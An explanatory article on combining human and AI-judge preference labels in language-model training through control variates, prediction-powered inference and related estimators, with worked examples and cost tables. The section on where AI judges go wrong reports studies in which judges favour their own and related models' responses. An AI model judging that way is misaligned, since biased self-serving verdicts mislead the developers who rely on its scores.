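# Control variates for combining human and AI feedback in model training

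## What are human and AI feedback, and why combine them?

A control variate is a second measurement that is correlated with the one a researcher cares about, and whose average the researcher knows or can estimate well. Statisticians use it to cancel part of the noise in an estimate. In language model training, developers care about human judgement, usually of which of two answers is better, and they rarely have enough of it. A second language model, the AI judge, can score the same answers far more cheaply, but its scores may be systematically wrong. Developers can combine the two by using the AI scores as a control variate. The AI scores reduce the noise in the estimate, and developers correct for the judge's errors using a small set of items that both humans and the judge have scored.

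### How preference pairs train a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a large corpus, and developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. The last stage steers the model towards answers that people prefer. This stage trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the better one. The human label Y is 1 if the rater prefers the first response and 0 if they prefer the second.

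In the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these pairs to fit a reward model, a network that assigns a number to any response. The usual assumption behind the fit, as Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, set it out, is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Take the margin m, which is the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second. The probability that a human prefers the first response is then 1/(1 + exp(−m)): one half at m = 0, and 88% at m = 2. Fitting the reward model means finding rewards that make this loss small on average, where y is the value of the label:

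log(1 + exp(m)) − y·m

At a margin of m = 2, the loss is 0.13 if the label agrees with the prediction (y = 1) and 2.13 if it disagrees (y = 0). The slope of the loss in m is the predicted probability minus the label, which is −0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so the slope is about seven times as steep when the label disagrees. Over many labels on similar pairs, the slopes average to zero when the predicted probability equals the share of labels that favour the first response, so anything that changes that share also changes what the model learns.

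Developers then use the reward model to train the language model, which in this role is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy is from a fixed reference policy. This penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point, and a larger β penalizes drift more.

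Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, skips the separate reward model. The policy that solves the penalised problem has a known form: its probability for a response is proportional to the reference policy's probability times exp(reward/β). Taking logarithms and rearranging, the reward equals β·log(policy probability / reference probability) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term is the same for both responses, so it drops out of the margin:

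m = β·[log(policy/reference) for the first response − log(policy/reference) for the second]

Developers put this m into the same logistic loss and train the policy directly on the pairs, but this method relies more heavily on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Xia and colleagues warn that when preferences are nearly unanimous, DPO can overfit the labels and the penalty on drift can lose its effect.

None of these steps depends on who supplied the label. Developers can show the prompt and both responses to an AI judge and use its score F in place of the human label, a practice called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Explaining how this substitution affects the result requires two terms from statistics.

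### Bias and variance

Suppose someone wants to know the average height of the adults in a town. Measuring ten randomly chosen residents barefoot gives an answer that is right on average but unreliable. If heights in the town have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the average of ten people typically misses by about 3 cm, and another ten people would give a different answer. This scatter from sample to sample is called variance. Measuring 10,000 residents with their shoes on gives an answer that varies by only about a millimetre from sample to sample but is too high by the thickness of a sole. This gap between the estimate's average over repeated samples and the truth is called bias. Measuring more people in shoes won't remove the bias, but measuring a few people both with and without shoes would.

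Statisticians usually judge an estimate by its mean squared error, which is the square of its bias plus its variance. A precise but biased estimate can therefore be better or worse than a noisy but unbiased one, depending on the sizes of the bias and the variances.

### Few human labels, and noisy ones

Human labels are the reference measurements, but they cost more than AI labels. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, paid crowdworkers about $0.15 to rate one short summary, and about $0.40 when they also had to edit it. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, puts the cost of an AI judge's comparison of two responses at roughly $0.001 to $0.015. These prices suggest that a human label costs from ten to more than a hundred times as much as an AI label, but the comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the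 prices are eight years apart.

People also disagree with each other. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two language researchers labelled the same 400 pairs of responses without knowing which models had written them, and gave the same label to 266 pairs. When Chaganty and colleagues had workers rate the overall quality of summaries, disagreement over a given summary added as much variance to the ratings as the real differences between summaries did. Human raters also make mistakes, but in what follows their judgement is the target of the estimate.

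With n = 500 human labels and opinion about evenly split, the share that favours one response has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many labels. This is a serious limit when the differences of interest are small. Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of 1.09 points between neighbours among the top ten models on one snapshot of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 10,000 labels.

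### Where AI judges go wrong

AI judges usually agree with human preferences. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them on MT-Bench, a set of response pairs with expert human votes. On pairs the humans did not call a tie, the judges matched the human label 79% to 85% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. When AI judgments are used as a training signal, it matters most whether the remaining errors lean in one direction.

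Some biases in AI feedback depend only on the order of the responses. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so each position should have won half the time. The deviation from one half was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4, and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, for which one position won about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B repeated its own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95, so averaging its answers would reproduce the bias more exactly rather than remove it.

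Newer judges appear much less affected by the order in which answers are presented. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports a position effect of −22 for GPT-4o and about zero for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But the effect also depends on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost none on MT-Bench (0.004), yet it had one of the most visible effects in *Tampered ML* (2026), where models had to choose between a research design and a copy with a planted flaw. Developers can present every pair twice, once in each order, and treat contradictory verdicts as ties. This cancels verdicts based only on position, but it also discards any information those pairs held. In the older open-weight models that Awuni and colleagues tested, the verdict reversed for 55.4% of pairs.

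The evidence conflicts on whether judges favor longer responses. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length with the verdict and found almost no correlation, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Soumik padded responses to about 2.8 times their length, so that an unbiased judge should have called a tie, and scored each judge from −1 (always chose the shorter) to +1 (always chose the longer). Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o near zero, and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. Padding isolates length better than a correlation across ordinary pairs, so Soumik's result probably deserves more weight, though it rests on 50 pairs.

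Formatting had a larger effect in the same experiments. Two human annotators chose markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) over plain prose with the same content 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is only 30 pairs, but the experiment compares the AI judges directly with humans, which most measurements of judge bias don't do.

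AI judges also tend to favour responses from themselves and from related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers to each, with the names hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven ranked them. The average gap was 1.22 places, with a gap of 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is with other AI judges because the physicians' review was not complete. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support to responses from their own model family, and the effect remained when human labels were added as a control for quality. Not every judge favours itself. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own output after controls for quality, but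 Llama 3 8B marked its own output down.

Better models have not eliminated this bias. Averaged over the twelve bias tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the median 2026 judge changes 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. Since the size and direction of the bias vary with the judge and the task, developers have to measure it against human labels on the items at hand instead of subtracting a published figure.

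### Why pooling does not solve it

The obvious way to use both sources is to pool all the labels. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write this baseline as a weighted loss in which the n human-labelled items get weight n/(n + N) and the N AI-labelled items get weight N/(n + N). The bias of the pooled loss is then the bias of the AI labels times N/(n + N), a fraction that approaches one as N grows.

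Suppose that, for one kind of response pair, humans are evenly split between the long response and the short one, while the AI judge picks the long one 60% of the time. With 500 human labels and 50,000 AI labels, the pooled share is 59.9%, with a standard error of about 0.2 points. The human labels alone would give 50%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Pooling therefore makes the estimate ten times more precise but centres it on the wrong value, and training with the logistic loss will produce a margin of about 0.4 in favour of the long response when the margin should be zero. Giving the human labels extra weight reduces this bias but brings back their noise.

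Xia and colleagues used pooling as the baseline in their experiments. In one, they trained a small model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They created "AI" labels by flipping 40% of the true labels at random, and kept the true label for a fifth of the pairs. The model trained with DPO on the pooled labels beat the starting model 83.9% of the time. The win rate was 93.3% with a correction based on the pairs that had both labels, and 96.1% with true labels throughout. Random flips are a crude stand-in for a real judge. They move every preference towards 50%, so that a 90% preference looks like 58%, but they do not introduce a bias towards long or familiar answers. The "true" labels in this task also came from a language model, GPT-4o mini. A second test, on dialogue, used a weak model's actual labels, which agreed with a stronger model's 62% of the time. The correction raised the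 win rate in that test from 72.3% to 79.1% at the lower of two sampling temperatures. Neither test included a model trained on the small trusted set alone, so they show how much worse pooling did than the correction, but not how much the AI labels added.

### From simulation to preference training

The correction comes from computer simulation, where researchers pair the output they want to estimate with a related quantity whose mean they already know. If the related quantity comes out above its mean in a given run, the output probably did too, so they adjust it downwards. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) cites work by Nelson from 1987 for the technique and applies it to reinforcement learning, using a rough simulator alongside an accurate one.

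Chaganty and colleagues brought control variates to language evaluation in 2018. For the cheap measurements, they used automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which counts the overlap between a system's text and a reference text. Their estimate was unbiased, but it cut the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%, because the human ratings were noisy and the metrics correlated poorly with human judgement on individual items (0.31 for one question-answering system). AI judges are a much stronger second measurement than ROUGE, and *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) uses them to estimate how often one language model beats another.

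In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues published prediction-powered inference (PPI), a general framework for drawing valid conclusions from a few true labels and many predictions by any model. From 2024, researchers applied the idea to preference training, where they correct a loss or its gradient instead of a single average. According to Frankel and colleagues, in 2025 Shoham and colleagues built the correction into gradient steps for general model training, and in 2026 Ao and colleagues combined it with an older method for reducing gradient noise. Frankel and colleagues describe their work as the first to scale the approach to the post-training of language models. The largest model they trained in full has three billion parameters.

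## How does a control variate correct the bias and reduce the noise?

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. In every pair, the first response comes from the model being tested, so the average of the human label Y is that model's win rate. Suppose the true win rate is 0.60 and the developer has human labels for n = 200 pairs. The share of wins in this sample has a standard error of 0.035, so an estimate of 0.57 or 0.63 would not be unusual.

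Suppose an AI judge picks the first response in 68% of pairs and humans pick it in 60%, so the judge picks it eight points too often. The judge and the humans both choose the first response in 54% of pairs and the second in 26%, so they agree on 80%. Only the judge chooses the first response in another 14%, and only the humans do in the remaining 6%. These figures are invented, but 80% agreement is in the range that Norman and colleagues measured for current judges.

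### Starting from a known average

In the classical setting the average of the second measurement is known exactly. Suppose, then, that the developer knows the judge's average over the whole pool of pairs to be 0.68. In the 200 labelled pairs, humans prefer the first response 124 times (0.62) and the judge prefers it 142 times (0.71). The judge's 0.71 is three points above its known average, so the human share is probably too high as well, and the developer should lower it:

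corrected estimate = Ȳ(n) − λ·[F̄(n) − μ]

Here Ȳ(n) and F̄(n) are the averages of the human labels and the AI scores on the n labelled pairs, μ is the known average of the AI scores, and λ is the correction weight.

The size of the adjustment depends on how closely the human labels follow the judge's. When the judge picks the first response, humans prefer it 79.4% of the time (0.54/0.68). When the judge picks the second, humans still prefer the first 18.8% of the time (0.06/0.32). The difference, 0.607, is the slope of a regression of Y on F, which equals Cov(Y,F)/Var(F). So when the judge's average is three points too high, the human average tends to be about 1.8 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 0.62 − 0.607 × 0.03 = 0.602.

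The correction doesn't improve every sample. If humans had preferred the first response in only 58% of the same 200 pairs, the same adjustment would have moved the estimate to 0.562, further from the truth. The gain is an average over the samples the developer might have drawn. Cortinovis and Caron (2025), in *FAB-PPI*, give the variance of the estimate in this classical case:

[Var(Y) − 2λ·Cov(Y,F) + λ²·Var(F)]/n

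The middle term is the noise the AI scores cancel, and the last term is the noise they add. If the correlation ρ between human and AI scores is positive, the total is below the human-only variance for any λ between zero and twice the regression slope. The variance is lowest when λ equals the slope, where it is (1 − ρ²)·Var(Y)/n.

In the example, Var(Y) is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, Var(F) is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176, and Cov(Y,F) is 0.54 − 0.60 × 0.68 = 0.132. So ρ is about 0.58 and ρ² is about 0.33, which means the correction removes about a third of the variance and reduces the standard error from 0.0346 to 0.0283. The judge's eight-point bias isn't used in the calculation. If the AI scores were numbers on a scale and the judge added the same constant to each, it would raise F̄(n) and μ equally and cancel.

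### Estimating the judge's average

Nobody knows a language model's average verdict on a pool of pairs until the model has judged them. Developers estimate it by running the judge on N further pairs, and put that average, F̄(N), in place of μ:

corrected estimate = Ȳ(n) + λ·[F̄(N) − F̄(n)]

Over repeated samples, Ȳ(n) averages 0.60, while F̄(N) and F̄(n) both average 0.68. The judge's bias is in both AI averages and cancels, so the bracket averages zero and the whole expression averages 0.60 for any λ. This holds however accurate the judge is, provided that the developer fixed λ without looking at these labels and the labelled pairs are a random draw from the same pool as the others. Non-random labelling can bring the bias back.

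To find the noise, group the terms by the pairs they come from. The labelled pairs contribute the average of Y − λF, and the further pairs contribute λ times the average of F. The two sets of pairs are independent, so their variances add:

variance = Var(Y − λF)/n + λ²·Var(F)/N

Expanding the first term gives

variance = Var(Y)/n − 2λ·Cov(Y,F)/n + λ²·Var(F)·(1/n + 1/N)

As a function of λ this is a parabola. Its slope is zero at the best weight,

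λ = [N/(N + n)]·Cov(Y,F)/Var(F)

and substituting this weight gives the smallest variance the estimate can have:

(Var(Y)/n)·[1 − ρ²·N/(N + n)]

The only change from the classical case is the factor N/(N + n), which lowers the weight when the judge's average is uncertain. With N = 10,000 further pairs, the factor is 0.98, the best λ is 0.595, and the standard error is 0.0284, practically the same as with a known average. With N = 1,000, the standard error would be 0.0294. With N = 200, the best λ falls to 0.30 and the standard error rises to 0.0316, because the judge's average on the further pairs is as noisy as its average on the labelled ones. Beyond a few thousand pairs, more AI scores hardly help. The variance can't fall below the variance floor, (1 − ρ²)·Var(Y)/n, which only more human labels or a better-correlated judge can lower.

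The judge's average over 10,000 verdicts has a standard error of only 0.005, but it is off by 0.08, nearly three times the corrected estimate's standard error. Collecting more verdicts would not remove that error.

### Full weight, and when it backfires

The simplest choice is λ = 1, which is the original form of PPI. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, write the estimate the other way round, as the AI average minus the judge's measured error:

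F̄(N) − [F̄(n) − Ȳ(n)]

"Prediction-Powered Inference" uses the term "rectifier" for the quantity that the bracket estimates. Suppose the judge's average on the 10,000 further pairs is 0.68. In the sample above, the judge gave 0.71 where humans gave 0.62, so its measured error is 0.09 and the PPI estimate is 0.68 − 0.09 = 0.59. Rearranging the terms gives the corrected estimate with λ = 1.

When N is large, nearly all the noise in the PPI estimate comes from measuring the judge's error on the few labelled pairs. That part has variance Var(Y − F)/n, while the estimate from human labels alone has variance Var(Y)/n. With 0/1 labels, Y − F is 0 when human and judge agree and ±1 when they disagree, so its variance is the disagreement rate minus the square of the bias, or 0.20 − 0.0064 = 0.194. This is less than Var(Y) = 0.24, so giving the judge full weight helps a little. The standard error is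 0.031, compared with 0.035 for human labels alone and 0.028 at the best weight.

A worse judge could leave both averages unchanged. In this example, humans still prefer the first response in 60% of pairs and the judge still picks it in 68%, but both choose it in only 46.5%. Agreement drops to 65%, compared with 53.6% for two raters with the same averages who ignored the content of the pairs. The variance of Y − F rises to 0.344, well above the 0.24 variance of Y, and the standard error with λ = 1 becomes 0.042. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is noisier than one based on the human labels alone.

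The best weight for this judge is 0.26, which gives a standard error of 0.0336. The table shows the effect of each choice of λ for the two judges. The doubly robust estimate, discussed below, uses the weight N/(N + n).

| Correction weight | Standard error, 80% agreement | Standard error, 65% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (human labels only) | 0.0346 | 0.0346 |
| λ = 1 (PPI) | 0.0315 | 0.0417 |
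| λ = N/(N + n) = 0.98 (doubly robust) | 0.0312 | 0.0413 |
| Best λ (0.59 and 0.26) | 0.0284 | 0.0336 |

The variance is a parabola in λ with its lowest point at the best λ, so it returns to its human-only value (λ = 0) at twice the best λ. Full weight (λ = 1) therefore reduces the variance only if the best λ is above one half. With the averages used here, that requires agreement above about 76%, which many judges would not reach on hard comparisons.

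The agreement rate a judge needs for λ = 1 to help also depends on the win rate. If humans split evenly, Var(Y) is 0.25 and a judge without bias needs to agree with them on about 75% of pairs. If humans prefer the first response 90% of the time, Var(Y) is only 0.09 and the judge needs about 91% agreement. A developer therefore can't tell whether an agreement rate is high enough without knowing how lopsided the human preferences are.

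### Tuning the weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) address this problem in *PPI++* by choosing λ from the data, which they call power tuning. For an average, their formula is the best weight derived above, with estimates in place of the true values. They estimate the covariance of Y and F from the n labelled items, the only ones with both scores, and the variance of F from all N + n items.

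The first PPI++ simulation drew true values from a normal distribution with variance 1 and formed predictions by adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 2. It used N = 10,000 predictions alongside a smaller labelled set. Ignoring the small factor for N, the best weights on the predictions are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.2, respectively. PPI++ behaved like PPI at the lowest noise and much like the human-only estimate at the highest.

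In the middle setting, the prediction error has the same variance as the true values, so PPI with λ = 1 does no better than the labels alone (λ = 0), while λ = 0.5 halves the variance of the estimate. A developer who tried only λ = 0 and λ = 1 would wrongly conclude that the predictions were useless. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that PPI++ performed much better than either in this setting.

They also tested it on real data, first by estimating deforestation in the Amazon from 1,596 locations with both a true label and a prediction. Each location they moved into the labelled set left one fewer for the predictions, so N shrank as n grew. Once the labelled set was large, PPI did worse than the labels alone because the average of the predictions had become too uncertain to deserve full weight. PPI++, which accounts for that uncertainty through the factor N/(N + n), did better than either.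 In another test, with over 1.3 million galaxy images and a very accurate classifier, tuning made no visible difference.

Survey statisticians have used both estimators for decades. According to Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *No Free Lunch*, PPI for an average is the difference estimator from survey statistics, and PPI++ is the generalised regression estimator, which surveys use when they have some information about everyone but answers from only a few. Mani and colleagues also point out that the method Chaganty and colleagues used in 2018 to correct automatic language metrics is largely identical to PPI++. PPI's novelty is mainly its extension to quantities other than averages.

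### The doubly robust weight

Another choice of λ comes from work on missing data, which treats the N further pairs as cases whose human labels are missing. The estimator for this situation, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), averages the AI score over all N + n pairs and then adds the average of human label minus AI score over the n labelled pairs. Statisticians call it doubly robust because, in large samples, it gives the right answer if either the predictions of the missing labels or the probabilities that items were labelled are correct. A developer who picks the labelled pairs at random knows those probabilities, so the estimate can be right even if the judge's predictions are wrong.

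In the notation used here, the AIPW estimate is

Ȳ(n) − F̄(n) + [n·F̄(n) + N·F̄(N)]/(N + n)

Collecting the F̄(n) terms turns this into the corrected estimate with λ = N/(N + n), as Angelopoulos and colleagues note in *PPI++*. This weight accounts for the uncertainty in the judge's average but not for how well the judge's scores track the human labels. In the example, the weight is 0.98 and the standard error is 0.0312, barely lower than PPI's.

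The doubly robust weight, N/(N + n), is the best one when Cov(Y,F) equals Var(F), which holds for a calibrated judge. A calibrated judge's scores match how often humans prefer the first response, so humans prefer it in 70% of the pairs scored 0.7. The judge in the example isn't calibrated, because it gives only 0 or 1, and humans prefer the first response in 79.4% of the pairs it scores 1. If the developer replaced every 1 by 0.794 and every 0 by 0.188, the doubly robust weight would be the best one, and the standard error would drop to 0.0284, the same value that tuning λ achieves with the raw verdicts.

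Tuning is a simple form of recalibration, and Lee and Kim (2026) derive it as such in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*. PPI amounts to regressing the human quantity on the AI quantity with the slope fixed at one and only the intercept fitted, while PPI++ fits the slope too.

When a calibrated judge's score equals the expected human label for each pair, PPI provably reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound, the lowest large-sample variance possible without further assumptions about the data. With a bare verdict, PPI usually has a higher variance, because the judge gives the same score to a pair that splits human opinion 55 to 45 and to one that nearly everyone decides the same way. Developers who can get a probability from the judge may therefore do better to use it, provided it carries information about how people would split.

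### When the AI-scored set includes the labelled pairs

So far the N AI-scored pairs and the n human-labelled pairs have been separate. Developers often run the judge on one large set instead and send a random subset to human raters. Lee and Kim analyse this arrangement, and *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* uses it too.

The labelled pairs then enter both AI averages and partly cancel. Write F̄(all) for the average over all N + n pairs. Then

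F̄(all) − F̄(n) = [N/(N + n)]·[F̄(N) − F̄(n)]

A weight of 1 on the left-hand difference is the same as a weight of N/(N + n) on the difference between separate sets. PPI with overlapping sets is therefore the doubly robust estimate, and the best weight is Cov(Y,F)/Var(F), without the factor N/(N + n). Letting the sets overlap changes neither the best estimate nor its variance.

A developer who applies the factor N/(N + n) to an overlapping set shrinks the weight twice. With 10,000 further pairs (N) and 200 labels (n), this mistake reduces the weight by only 2%, but when N and n are equal, it halves the weight.

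### What it costs to estimate the weight

In the proof that the corrected estimate is unbiased, λ was fixed, but PPI++ calculates λ from the same 200 human labels used in the estimate. The estimated covariance may tend to be higher or lower in samples where F̄(n) is unusually high. The product of λ and the bracketed term then no longer averages exactly zero, so the corrected estimate is no longer exactly unbiased.

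Mani and colleagues work out the exact bias for an average when N is so large that the developer knows the mean μ and the variance of the AI scores:

bias = [2μ·Cov(Y,F) − Cov(Y,F²)]/[n·Var(F)]

When verdicts are 0 or 1, F² equals F, and the expression for the bias simplifies to (2μ − 1)·Cov(Y,F)/[n·Var(F)]. With the 80% judge and 200 labels, the bias is 0.36 × 0.607/200, or about 0.001, while the standard error is 0.028. With 20 labels, the bias would be 0.011 and the standard error about 0.09. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard error only in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias soon becomes unimportant as n grows.

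Much of the practical literature therefore ignores this bias. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* estimates λ from the same labels, calls the bias negligible, and checks this by rerunning each evaluation 1,000 times on resampled data. The mean squared error fell to near zero as the number of labels grew, but this would happen even with a bias of order 1/n. The errors also followed the curve predicted for the best weight, which is better evidence that estimating λ did little harm. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) similarly finds that estimating the weights of a related estimator introduces a bias but, under the paper's conditions, gives the same large-sample variance as the best weights.

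The second drawback is extra noise, because λ is estimated poorly when there are few labels, and the errors add variance. *PPI++* says its confidence intervals "always improve on classical intervals", but the proof applies only as the number of labels grows without limit. Mani and colleagues show that if Y and F are normally distributed, PPI++ beats human labels alone only when the correlation between Y and F exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.07 for 200 labels and 0.24 for 20. The weak judge's correlation of 0.25 exceeds both, but only slightly for 20 labels.

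The remaining problem is that the confidence interval can be too narrow, because the usual variance formula treats the estimated λ as if the developer had known it in advance. The formula starts from the human-only variance and subtracts a squared covariance, which can't be negative, so the interval is narrower than the human-only one even when the judge's verdicts are random. Mani and colleagues tested the PPI++ intervals on protein data, using predictions that had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth. With 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the human-only intervals did.

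Sample splitting, also called cross-fitting, removes the bias and most of the overconfidence. The developer divides the labelled pairs into two random halves, estimates λ on one half, and uses that λ to compute the corrected estimate on the other. The developer then swaps the halves, repeats the process, and averages the two results. Because the λ used on each half is estimated from the other half, the original proof of unbiasedness applies again. Nelson proposed splitting for control variates in simulation in 1990.

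Splitting means that each λ is estimated from only half the labels. This raises the correlation threshold for normal data to 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is 0.10 for 200 labels and 0.35 for 20. Mani and colleagues also derive an exact variance for any distribution. When the judge's average is known, their formula gives a standard error of 0.0285 with the 80% judge at 200 labels, compared with 0.0283 for the ideal weight. The 65% judge slightly lowers the standard error at 200 labels, from 0.0346 to 0.0337, but raises it at 20 labels, from 0.110 to 0.113.

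Splitting can add only a little variance once there are a few hundred labels. If the AI scores are unrelated to the human labels, it multiplies the human-only variance by 1 + 2/(n − 2), an increase of 1% at 200 labels and 11% at 20. Estimating λ without splitting may give a smaller error, as it tended to in the protein experiments, so splitting is most useful when the developer needs a valid confidence interval as well as a good point estimate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that having to estimate λ made little practical difference in simulations with 20 to 100 labels. The largest gap between the simulated and predicted chance of detecting an effect was 0.037 with an estimated λ and 0.023 with the ideal one.

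PPI also assumes that the judge's scores don't depend on the labels that measure its error. If a developer fine-tunes the judge on the 200 labelled pairs and then measures its error on those same pairs, the judge will look more accurate than it is on the other 10,000. Lee and Kim recommend splitting the labels here too, training the judge on some, measuring its error on the rest, and then rotating which labels are used for each. For a class of simpler predictors, they also give a variance correction that needs only one round of training. Retraining a language model on each part of the labels is the more general remedy, but it takes more computation.

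## How many human labels can it save?

If AI scores are free and unlimited, the best weight reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²) times that of human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and AI scores. The developer then needs only (1 − ρ²) times as many human labels for the same precision, so the correction can save at most a fraction ρ² of them. In the running example, the judge that agrees with humans on 80% of pairs has a ρ² of 0.33, so about 133 labels with the correction are as precise as 200 without it.

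Some researchers report the same result as a gain in effective sample size, the number of ordinary labels that would give equal precision. Each corrected label is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) ordinary ones, so a 33% saving in labels is a 50% gain in effective sample size, and a 50% saving is a 100% gain. The gain is always the larger percentage, so papers that use different measures can be compared only after converting one into the other.

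Papers on AI judges report agreement more often than correlation. If humans and the judge each choose the first response half the time, ρ equals twice the agreement rate minus one. Agreement of 70% then gives a ρ² of 0.16, 80% gives 0.36, and 90% gives 0.64. Saving half the human labels requires agreement of about 85%.

When a model wins most of its comparisons, a judge can agree with humans often and still save no human labels. Suppose the model wins 90% of its comparisons, and the judge awards it a win 90% of the time at random. The judge and the humans agree on 82% of pairs, and the judge's average is exactly right, but its verdicts carry no information about which comparisons the model lost. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this can happen at any agreement rate from 50% up to just under 100%. They suggest balanced agreement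 as a better guide, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on the model's wins and its accuracy on the model's losses. The random judge scores 90% on wins and 10% on losses, so its balanced agreement is 50%, which correctly indicates that it saves no labels.

### Disagreement among humans

Even a judge that understood human preferences perfectly could not reach a ρ² of 1, because people disagree. Suppose that 90% of people would prefer the first response in half of the pairs, and 30% would prefer it in the other half. The overall win rate is 60%, so Var(Y) is 0.24, as in the running example. Now suppose an ideal judge scores every pair with the exact share, 0.9 or 0.3. These scores lie 0.3 above or below their average of 0.6, so their variance is 0.09. The judge is calibrated, so Cov(Y,F) also equals 0.09, and

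ρ² = Cov(Y,F)²/[Var(Y)·Var(F)] = 0.09²/(0.24 × 0.09) = 0.375

The other 0.15 of the variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7. It comes from which person happened to rate the pair, so a judge that sees only the prompt and the responses can't predict it. The ideal judge therefore saves at most 37.5% of the labels.

If this judge had to give a verdict instead of a probability, it would match an individual human on 90% of the clear pairs and 70% of the others, or 80% overall. So 80% agreement may mean that the judge makes many mistakes, or that it makes none and the humans disagree with each other. In the second case, a better judge would not save any more human labels.

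Developers can tell which case applies by having two people label the same pairs. If the two raters are interchangeable and preferences are evenly split overall, the cap on ρ² is twice their agreement rate minus one. The two researchers in *Who Judges Matters* gave the same label to about two thirds of their pairs. If their labels were choices between two responses, that would imply a cap of about one third.

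Chaganty and colleagues worked out this limit for automatic metrics in 2018. They split the variance of human ratings into real differences between outputs and disagreement about the same output. γ is the disagreement variance divided by the variance from real differences. A metric can predict only the real differences, so it can save at most 1/(1 + γ) of the labels. For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was 1.00, so a perfect metric would have saved half the labels. It would have saved 45% for fluency (γ = 1.23) and 62% for redundancy (γ = 0.61).

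Changing the raters' task raised the maximum saving. When workers edited a summary and the researchers counted the changes, γ fell to 0.36, which allows a saving of up to 74%, but each edited summary cost more than twice as much. Chaganty and colleagues estimate that they could have cut the number of judgements by a factor of about 3 with a perfect metric, or about 1.5 with the existing metrics and perfectly consistent humans. With the metrics and raters they had, they saved about 10%.

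Collecting several labels per pair raises ρ² without saving any labels. With three raters per pair, the disagreement in the example above falls from 0.15 to 0.05, and the ideal judge's ρ² rises from 0.375 to 0.64. But 300 labels then cover only 100 pairs. With the ideal judge, the corrected estimate has the same variance as with one label on each of 300 pairs, and with any worse judge its variance is higher. A saving calculated relative to majority votes therefore overstates the saving in individual labels.

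### The cost of AI scores

AI scores are cheap but not free, and each human label the correction saves takes several of them. Let c_h be the price of a human label and c_a the price of an AI score. The judge has to score all N + n pairs, so the total cost is

c_h·n + c_a·(N + n)

The variance at the best weight, rearranged to separate the two sources, is

Var(Y)·[(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(N + n)]

More human labels shrink the first term, and more AI scores shrink the second. The budget is best spent when another dollar on either one reduces the variance by the same amount. One more human label reduces the first term by about (1 − ρ²)/n², and one more AI score reduces the second by about ρ²/(N + n)². Dividing each by its price and setting them equal gives the best ratio of AI-scored to human-labelled pairs:

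(N + n)/n = √[ρ²·c_h/((1 − ρ²)·c_a)]

With ρ² = 1/3 and human labels a hundred times as expensive as AI scores, the ratio is √50, or about 7. Putting it back into the cost gives the total as a fraction of what human labels alone would cost for the same precision:

[√(1 − ρ²) + √(ρ²·c_a/c_h)]²

This comes to 0.76, so the developer saves 24%, compared with 33% if AI scores were free. If a human label costs $1 and an AI score costs one cent, the developer pays $153 for 143 human labels and about 1,010 AI scores, instead of $200 for 200 human labels.

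At low correlations, the cost of the AI scores can offset most of the saving. The table shows the result for four values of ρ². The last column shows how many times more a human label must cost than an AI score before the correction saves any money.

| ρ² (saving if AI scores are free) | AI scores per human label, 100-fold price gap | Total saving, 100-fold gap | Total saving, 1,000-fold gap | Break-even price gap |
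|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3.7 | 5% | 10% | 31-fold |
| 0.25 | 5.8 | 16% | 22% | 14-fold |
| 0.33 | 7.1 | 24% | 30% | 10-fold |
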